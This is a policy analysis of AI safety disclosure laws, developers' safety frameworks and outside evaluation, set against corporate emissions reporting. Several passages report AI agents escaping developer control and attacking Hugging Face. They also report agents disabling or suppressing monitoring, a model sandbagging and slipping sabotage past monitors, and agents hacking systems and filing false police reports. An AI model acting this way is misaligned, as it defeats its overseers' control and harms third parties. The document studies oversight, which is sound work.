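| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

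All three states divide information similarly between the public and officials. The public sees the frameworks and the reports on new models, while incident reports and assessments of internal use stay confidential. Illinois also requires developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report. They must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make developers easier to compare if they report comparable things.

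New York's most important addition may be the power it gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write further rules. The office can consider extra reporting or publication requirements if it thinks they would improve safety and transparency, so it could ask for more specific information about tests without a new law. Large developers must register with the office and pay for its work.

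The laws in California, New York and Illinois could matter well beyond those states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the EU's privacy rules. The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws, including through a December 2025 executive order that threatened some states' federal funding. According to the center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or withdraw legislation but did not stop the other three states' laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

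In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, it would turn the three states' approach into a single national framework and override other state laws.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU prescribes more of the testing itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but developers must evaluate their models whether or not they sign it. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

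According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, the code's safety chapter identifies four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must describe how each risk it identifies could arise in the real world and then analyse that risk. A signatory therefore cannot ignore manipulation, although it could under SB 53.

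Signatories must also run lighter evaluations at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training, and complete a full risk assessment before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They can choose among methods that include benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, but they must leave room for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected abilities. The code does not name a particular benchmark or set a pass mark.

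The text published by the European Commission (2025) does address the quality of the work. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer could still argue about what the state of the art is, but would find it harder to defend a weaker test when its rivals routinely ran a better one.

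The code thus influences which risks developers test for, at what stage they test and how much effort they put in, all of which SB 53 leaves largely to them. It also contains a duty to improve, since signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They write the criteria for that judgement themselves, so this duty has some of the same weakness as California's framework.

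Signatories have to publish only high-level summaries, and only when these are needed to reduce risks. They give the Commission's AI Office much more, including an unredacted copy of their framework. They also send it a report on each model's risks and safeguards before the model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure within two.

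Confidential reports can contain more detail than public ones. A full account of how a model helped volunteers plan a biological attack might be useful to an attacker, and a developer will be more open about a weakness if its rivals cannot read the report. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, so it does not need public pressure to make a developer act.

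Under the American greenhouse gas programme, plants apparently cut their emissions because managers could compare their figures with rivals'. An AI developer that cannot see how thoroughly its rivals test for manipulation has less to compare itself with, so this effect may be lost. The EU's approach therefore depends more on how well the AI Office reads the reports and how willing it is to act on them.

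### How the AI laws compare with corporate reporting rules

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code reproduces the conditions under which carbon disclosure worked best. SB 53 requires prominent publication but sets no common unit of measurement, and the EU code requires measurement but little publication.

SB 53 is closest to the NFRD, under which companies chose their own indicators. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) improves on the NFRD by requiring companies to describe how they decided which topics to report, and AI regulators could copy this requirement without specifying any tests. SB 53 does not require developers to list the risks they considered and explain why they left some out, but New York's new office could ask for this under its power to consider extra publication requirements. A developer might answer that it had seen no evidence of a risk, so the explanation would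 be useful only if the developer also had to state whether it had looked for any.

| | British carbon rule | CSRD | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to report? | The government | The company chooses material topics, and the standards set the data points | The developer, within subjects set by law | The code names four risks, and the developer adds others and chooses the tests |
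| Is measurement compulsory? | Yes, for Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Yes for emissions if climate change is material, but companies can estimate much of the data | Only as far as the developer's own framework requires | Yes, but no particular test |
| Is there a common unit? | Yes, tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | For emissions and some other topics | No | No |
| Who sees the results? | The public | The public | The public sees summaries for released models, and the state sees summaries on internal use | Mainly the AI Office |

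## What AI developers have tested and published under the laws

In SB 53's first year, the law more clearly changed developers' safety documents than their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a framework to satisfy the law and kept a separate voluntary one. OpenAI also began testing its models more thoroughly for misaligned behaviour, but it links the most important changes to a July 2026 security incident and to its models' growing abilities.

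### Safety frameworks before SB 53

In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighting some more heavily than others. One criterion was whether the company had a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it described a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. The median score was 0%.

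Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a developer that tested thoroughly but promised little would score badly. The standard was also demanding because it drew on practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if, on every criterion, it matched the best practice among the 12. For example, if one company scored 60% for setting risk limits and 0% for audits, and another scored the reverse, each would average 30%. A company that adopted the stronger practice from each would score 60%.

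| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies can learn from what others publish, as American cement makers apparently did from each other's emissions figures. The scores suggest that AI developers could learn a good deal about governance this way, but less about how to set limits on risk and measure models against them. They would also find few examples of how to look for previously unknown risks, because most developers scored near zero on that.

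Most developers used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their promises about major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify such changes publicly, but it does not stop them from writing vague promises. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a developer violating its own framework.

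### Separate frameworks for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its existing *Preparedness Framework*. The new document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI describes it as applying relevant parts of its existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations".

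As written, the new framework covers more than OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, which defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, close to the thresholds in SB 53. It also lists the four risks that the EU code singles out, two of which had no category of their own in the older framework.

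| Risk | A category in the *Preparedness Framework*? | In the *Frontier Governance Framework* | In OpenAI's 2026 system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Three tiers | Assessed under the older framework |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Three tiers | Assessed under the older framework |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Part of loss of control | Assessed under the older framework |
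| Other loss of control | No | Three tiers that OpenAI calls exploratory | Related tests, but no tier |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No tiers | No section of its own |

The laws almost certainly influenced this list, but a new category does not necessarily lead to a new test. OpenAI added harmful manipulation to its framework without promising to test for it. The company says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which may involve thousands of individually harmless-looking posts from many accounts.

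The commitments to test are also flexible. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The EU code calls for lighter evaluations at points companies set in advance, but OpenAI says in its public framework only that it "may from time to time" run them. The unredacted framework that the EU's AI Office receives could be more specific.

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic had earlier separated its legal and voluntary commitments. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, while its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher describes the framework as "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached.

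Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that has accused several developers of breaking their own rules, so this is a critic's account. But it is consistent with the incentive SB 53 gives developers to avoid precise promises.

There is also a reasonable case for two documents, because a developer might delete details from its framework if every sentence could lead to a penalty. OpenAI says it uses the *Preparedness Framework* partly to advance the science of managing severe risks, which requires it to revise methods that don't work. Keeping that document voluntary may preserve information that the public would otherwise lose. However, the promises that reveal the most about a company's testing may then be unenforceable under SB 53.

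### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, the *Preparedness Framework* therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI had not fully put them in place.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently over long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. Gallagher writes that OpenAI had also said it lacked a robust way to test for this ability.

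If so, OpenAI benefited from not having a good test. A better test could have shown that the model needed the safeguards, but without one the company could reasonably say it had seen no such evidence. Economists' models of disclosure predict this incentive not to develop better tests, although there is no sign that OpenAI avoided developing one for that reason.

In September the Midas Project made a new accusation against OpenAI, this time under the *Frontier Governance Framework*. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the accusation covered the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had promised to assign each model a risk tier in all four categories but had not published any tiers. The system cards used the *Preparedness Framework* instead, which has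 no category for loss of control.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

The wording of the *Frontier Governance Framework* supports parts of each side's case. OpenAI set no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to publish. For cyberattacks, a reader can work out that the likely tier is Tier 3, the highest. The GPT-6 Astra card rates the model "Critical", meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which is almost the same as the description of Tier 3.

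The accusation is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it documents the results of its risk assessments in the reports that SB 53 requires. It also describes three tiers:

- Tier 1: the model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations.
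- Tier 2: the model is about as capable as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning.
- Tier 3: the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out attempts to evade human control.

OpenAI did run tests relevant to these tiers. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

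Those results leave it unclear whether Astra belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2. A model that "sometimes" evades monitors may not do so "reliably", and the framework sets no threshold for "reliably". Publishing a tier would have required OpenAI to state its own conclusion, which outsiders could challenge. OpenAI did test for the risk, and the main gap was in what it published about those tests.

OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, so it could argue that a tier was not "appropriate and practicable". It could also argue that the test results in the card were a sufficient summary. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court otherwise, and the framework's flexible wording would make that harder. GPT-6.2's system card, published two months after the accusation, still covers the older framework's three categories.

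### California's lawsuit

California has since sued OpenAI, but the suit concerns the attack on Hugging Face. The state announced an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month. It was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

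California then sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state could still base an argument on SB 53, because the competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices in general, but the choice suggests that it did not consider the new law its main legal basis. Under the competition law, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant,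 so it would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. It also wants any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details about all the incidents it knows of. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem.

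If the state's figures are right, OpenAI's public account left out most of what it knew, and investigators learned the larger number without relying on SB 53's reporting rules. An investigation can uncover test results a company has kept private, but only if someone ran the tests. It also depends on the company noticing incidents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

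The state also used OpenAI's own publications against it. In its complaint, the state cited OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and OpenAI's later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

Other developers may conclude that publishing bad results is risky but that hiding them is worse, since the state is suing OpenAI partly for misleading the public. A developer worried about both could choose not to look for such problems.

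### Google, xAI and the timing of tests

Google's testing has raised a question about when an updated model needs new tests. The company's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

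When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said the ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied. It later said it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

Google may therefore have done the testing on time and published the results late. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, so developers have some room to decide which updates count. A company that releases many small updates could reduce how often it has to publish, even if it tests every update.

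xAI, which develops the Grok models, made an unusually precise promise in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. It would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

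A score just below the limit could mean that xAI made the model more honest, trained it to do well on this particular test, or got a convenient result. Because the limit was a number, outsiders could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it, which they could not have done if xAI had promised only "acceptable" honesty. That precision would also make such a limit riskier to include in a legal framework under SB 53.

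### What changed in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests the company has completed. It includes a log of later edits, which helps readers tell new tests from new descriptions of earlier tests.

| Change | What kind of change it was |
|---|---|
| A new set of alignment tests, including tests of whether the model respects security boundaries | More testing |
| Alignment tests that can stop OpenAI's own staff from using a model | Testing at an earlier stage |
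| Two older tests of prompt injection dropped because recent models had made them too easy | Removal of outdated tests |
| Clearer warnings, six days after publication, about what the alignment results could show | Presentation |
| A chart comparing models removed "to reduce confusion" | Presentation |

In one exercise, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

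Testing before internal use is the most important change. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so testing them in the week before release would have been too late.

### Whether the laws caused the new tests

The best argument that the laws widened testing is that OpenAI's new alignment tests cover loss of control, a risk named in both SB 53 and the EU code. The European Commission's enforcement powers also took effect in August 2026, a month before OpenAI released Astra. A developer that expected questions from the Commission would have had good reason to prepare answers.

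But OpenAI gives other reasons for its new tests before internal use. According to the Astra card, the company introduced strict controls on training and testing after the Hugging Face incident. It strengthened its safeguards again when it decided Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it says the *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards even for internal use. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, by contrast, covers internal use only "in some cases". The new tests therefore seem to go further than what OpenAI promised in order to comply with the law.

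Similar incidents also gave other developers reasons to test more. A group of non-profits is suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several cases from 2026 in which AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. The complaint argues one side of a case, but any developer that read the news stories behind it would have had a reason to check its own agents, even without SB 53.

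More capable models also make new tests necessary. Developers have little reason to test whether a model can evade a monitor until the model can act independently for long enough to try. Older tests stop being useful when every new model passes them, as happened with the two prompt injection tests that OpenAI dropped.

Developers also revised their voluntary commitments for commercial reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but according to Gallagher he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

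That pressure could also affect testing under a law. When a bad result would force a company to stop work on a valuable model, the company has a reason to choose an easier test or interpret a borderline result generously. SB 53 lets developers avoid this problem by promising less, which may be why Anthropic's legal framework attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers.

The evidence that the laws changed how developers present their practices is much more direct. OpenAI describes its new framework as an explanation of how its practices meet regulatory requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote separate documents for legal purposes, and OpenAI added harmful manipulation to its list of risks without committing to test for it. Developers would have had little reason to do any of this without the laws.

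An effect of the laws on testing would be easier to identify for harmful manipulation than for loss of control. The EU code names manipulation, but the security incidents of 2026 gave developers little extra reason to test for it. If companies that had never tested for manipulation began to do so after signing the code, the law would be a likely cause. OpenAI has so far promised no such test, and Forlini found no section on manipulation in the company's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Google's framework already covered the risk at the start of 2026, so the dates when Google designed and first ran its tests would be better evidence than the appearance of those tests in a later model card.

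## Who checks the reports

An outside checker can find an error in a published figure more easily than a risk that the company never measured. The accountants who check European sustainability reports examine how a company chose its topics, but they seldom collect new data. Some AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company and run their own tests. But the developers still decide whom to admit, and much of what the evaluators see stays secret.

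### Limited and reasonable assurance

The CSRD requires companies to have an outside firm, usually an accounting firm, check their sustainability reports. The firm only has to provide limited assurance. For the furniture maker, the check would go roughly as follows.

The checker first learns how the company prepared its report and looks for places where a serious error is likely, such as the estimate of 24,000 tonnes of emissions from upholstery suppliers. It then questions managers and compares the figures with each other, with last year's and with what it knows about the industry. It might repeat the upholstery calculation and ask where the average of 0.4 kilograms per euro came from. If something looks wrong, such as kiln emissions that halved while production grew, the checker investigates until it finds a good explanation or an error for the company to correct.

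Finally, the checker signs a conclusion. In a clean conclusion, the checker states that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong. If the company leaves a serious error uncorrected, the checker issues a qualified conclusion, identifying the error and accepting the rest of the report. If the errors undermine the whole report, the checker issues an adverse conclusion.

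Reasonable assurance, the level that auditors provide for financial statements, takes more work and ends in a positive opinion.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Upholstery emissions | Repeat the calculation and ask about the average | Also trace a sample of the spending to invoices |
| Kiln emissions | Compare with last year's figure and with production | Also check gas bills and meter readings, and test how staff record them |
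| Clean conclusion | Nothing seen suggests a material error | The report is correct in all material respects |

Even reasonable assurance would confirm only that the company spent €60 million and used a defensible average, which is all the reporting standard requires. It would not establish how much the upholstery suppliers emit.

The EU had planned to move companies to reasonable assurance later, but the 2026 reform dropped that step. On 12 November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on draft standards for limited assurance, according to Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026). The Commission argues that staying with limited assurance keeps the burden on companies proportionate while preserving independent scrutiny.

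In more than 600 of the first CSRD reports, the four largest accounting firms did most of the checking and rarely qualified their conclusions, according to OneStop ESG's *Early CSRD Reports Show EU Sustainability Disclosure Becoming More Standardised*. Checks can still improve a report without leading to a qualified conclusion, because a company will usually correct an error before publication to avoid one. Müller credited the assurance requirement with prompting many companies to revise their figures. But a light check also misses errors, and readers cannot tell from the published conclusion whether a report was careful or had mistakes nobody noticed.

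### Checking what a company left out

Under the CSRD, the checker's conclusion covers how a company chose its topics as well as the information it reported. The furniture maker left out pollution because it scored a possible varnish leak below its threshold. A checker would read that scoring, ask who set the probability at 0.5 and why, and check whether the company had applied its threshold consistently and described its method accurately. The checker might also look at rivals' reports, news stories and complaints from neighbours. If other furniture makers all reported on pollution, the checker would ask why this one did not.

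This can uncover information that the company has but did not use. If the factory's files contained a laboratory report showing solvents in the river, the leak would count as actual harm and the checker could insist that the company disclose it.

If nobody has sampled the river, the checker has much less evidence to check. It judges whether the company followed the reporting standard, which lets companies rely on information they can get without undue cost or effort. The checker could challenge a probability with no evidence behind it, but it would not normally take a water sample itself. Reasonable assurance would make little difference, because the limit comes from the reporting standard.

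Checkers also seem to accept a wide range of judgements, including the very different thresholds that Collevecchio found. A checker can confirm that each company applied its own threshold, but that doesn't make the companies' reports comparable.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers have no equivalent of the CSRD's yearly check. SB 53 does not require an audit, and the audit required in Illinois does not start until 2028. The EU's code of practice calls for qualified independent evaluators to test models. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers have mostly worked through external connections to a model, without seeing the developer's own systems.

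The research group METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

In October METR published a more critical review of a different document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report, published in August, argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and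 alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

The reason for the verdict matters as much as the verdict. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm, each more capable model needs a new safety assessment. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily miss this.

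Anthropic set the questions by building its argument around eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its analysis of possible threats was sufficient. METR based its review solely on the internal version of the report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by contrast, Anthropic had also provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

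Even with this limited access, METR saw examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review could therefore draw on what Anthropic knew but had not published. METR could address problems that Anthropic had never looked for only by pointing out gaps in the argument.

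Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all its conclusions. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, also criticised the company, finding that it had not adequately supported its conclusion. These reviews show that Anthropic has let unfavourable findings appear, but not how often a developer with a veto would use it, because the public might never hear of a blocked review. The 12 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored lacked promises not to interfere with outside findings.

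### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar commitment. Charnock and colleagues call such arrangements embedded assessments. Two had already taken place on a small scale.

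In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's models came to hack Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

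The March exercise is the clearest case here of an outside check that widened what was tested. An accountant who reviews the furniture maker's scores works from the company's data, whereas METR's employee produced new evidence about a weakness that Anthropic had not found. In Dahm and colleagues' model, strict enforcement can strengthen a developer's incentive to avoid bad news by not testing. Outside testing weakens that incentive, because an evaluator can run the test anyway. But Anthropic agreed to the exercise voluntarily, so it is not evidence of what a disclosure law would do.

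Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three subjects: how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what restrictions they place on those agents, and whether their models are aligned. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and developers should give a reason whenever they refuse a request.

The proposal sets out four options for publishing the findings. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts to get harmful actions past a developer's monitor, and 30 succeed.

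| Option | What the public might learn |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing |
| A statement that the review took place | An evaluator examined the monitor |
| A summary report | The monitor had serious gaps |
| A detailed report | 30 of 100 attempts succeeded, how the evaluator made them, and what the developer has yet to fix |

Charnock and colleagues favour detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. If it ignored a serious problem, the evaluator could take the matter to the company's board and, in the worst cases, to the government.

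Anthropic began giving METR such access in October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). The first results came on 5 November and concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the models in question posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

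In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also put the central estimate just below two, but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, so an auditor who checked only for false statements might well have passed it, even though it omitted how close the figure was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

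### The White House Accord's auditors

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor. They agreed to the date under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company must form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

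"Monitor model safety" could mean reading a developer's test results, repeating the tests or looking for dangers the developer has overlooked. If auditors mainly check whether a company meets its own internal standards, they will have the same difficulty as the furniture maker's accountant. A company whose standards do not mention manipulation can pass without testing for it.

Auditors may also have too little to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that methods for measuring the risk are still unsettled. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rival developers could then copy what works, since they learn about each other's methods mainly from published work.

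### Independence, expertise and secrecy

European companies pay the accountants who check their sustainability reports, and AI developers will presumably pay the Accord's auditors. A checker that depends on a client's fees has reason to be lenient. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 without pay, which removes that reason but not every form of dependence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

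Anthropic's answer is to set conditions for its evaluators. For example, they should not own shares in the company. Contracts can also guarantee evaluators access in advance, and a detailed public report lets other experts judge whether the evaluator was too lenient. These measures help, but the developer can still choose its evaluator and end the arrangement. A regulator that appointed the auditors and charged developers for them would address the problem more directly. New York's new office already charges large developers for its own work, but the Illinois law leaves each developer to hire its own auditor.

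The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix quickly. One person carried out the March exercise, and METR has six people with the new access at Anthropic, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Charnock and colleagues suggest using several organisations with different expertise, and standard contracts so that evaluators spend less time negotiating. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply staff faster than non-profits can, but experience in tracing invoices doesn't help much in judging whether a model is hiding an ability. Until there are more evaluators, a thorough check of a few important systems would probably be more useful than a superficial check of everything.

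Secrecy limits what even a well-staffed evaluator can tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and disclosing details of a model's biological abilities could be even more dangerous.

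METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they would not know if Anthropic had published a shorter report without mentioning the cuts. They still cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

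Government officials could check parts of the reports confidentially. The EU's AI Office already receives unredacted frameworks, and SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of what they publish. An official who compared the published and unredacted versions could see whether a developer had removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result.
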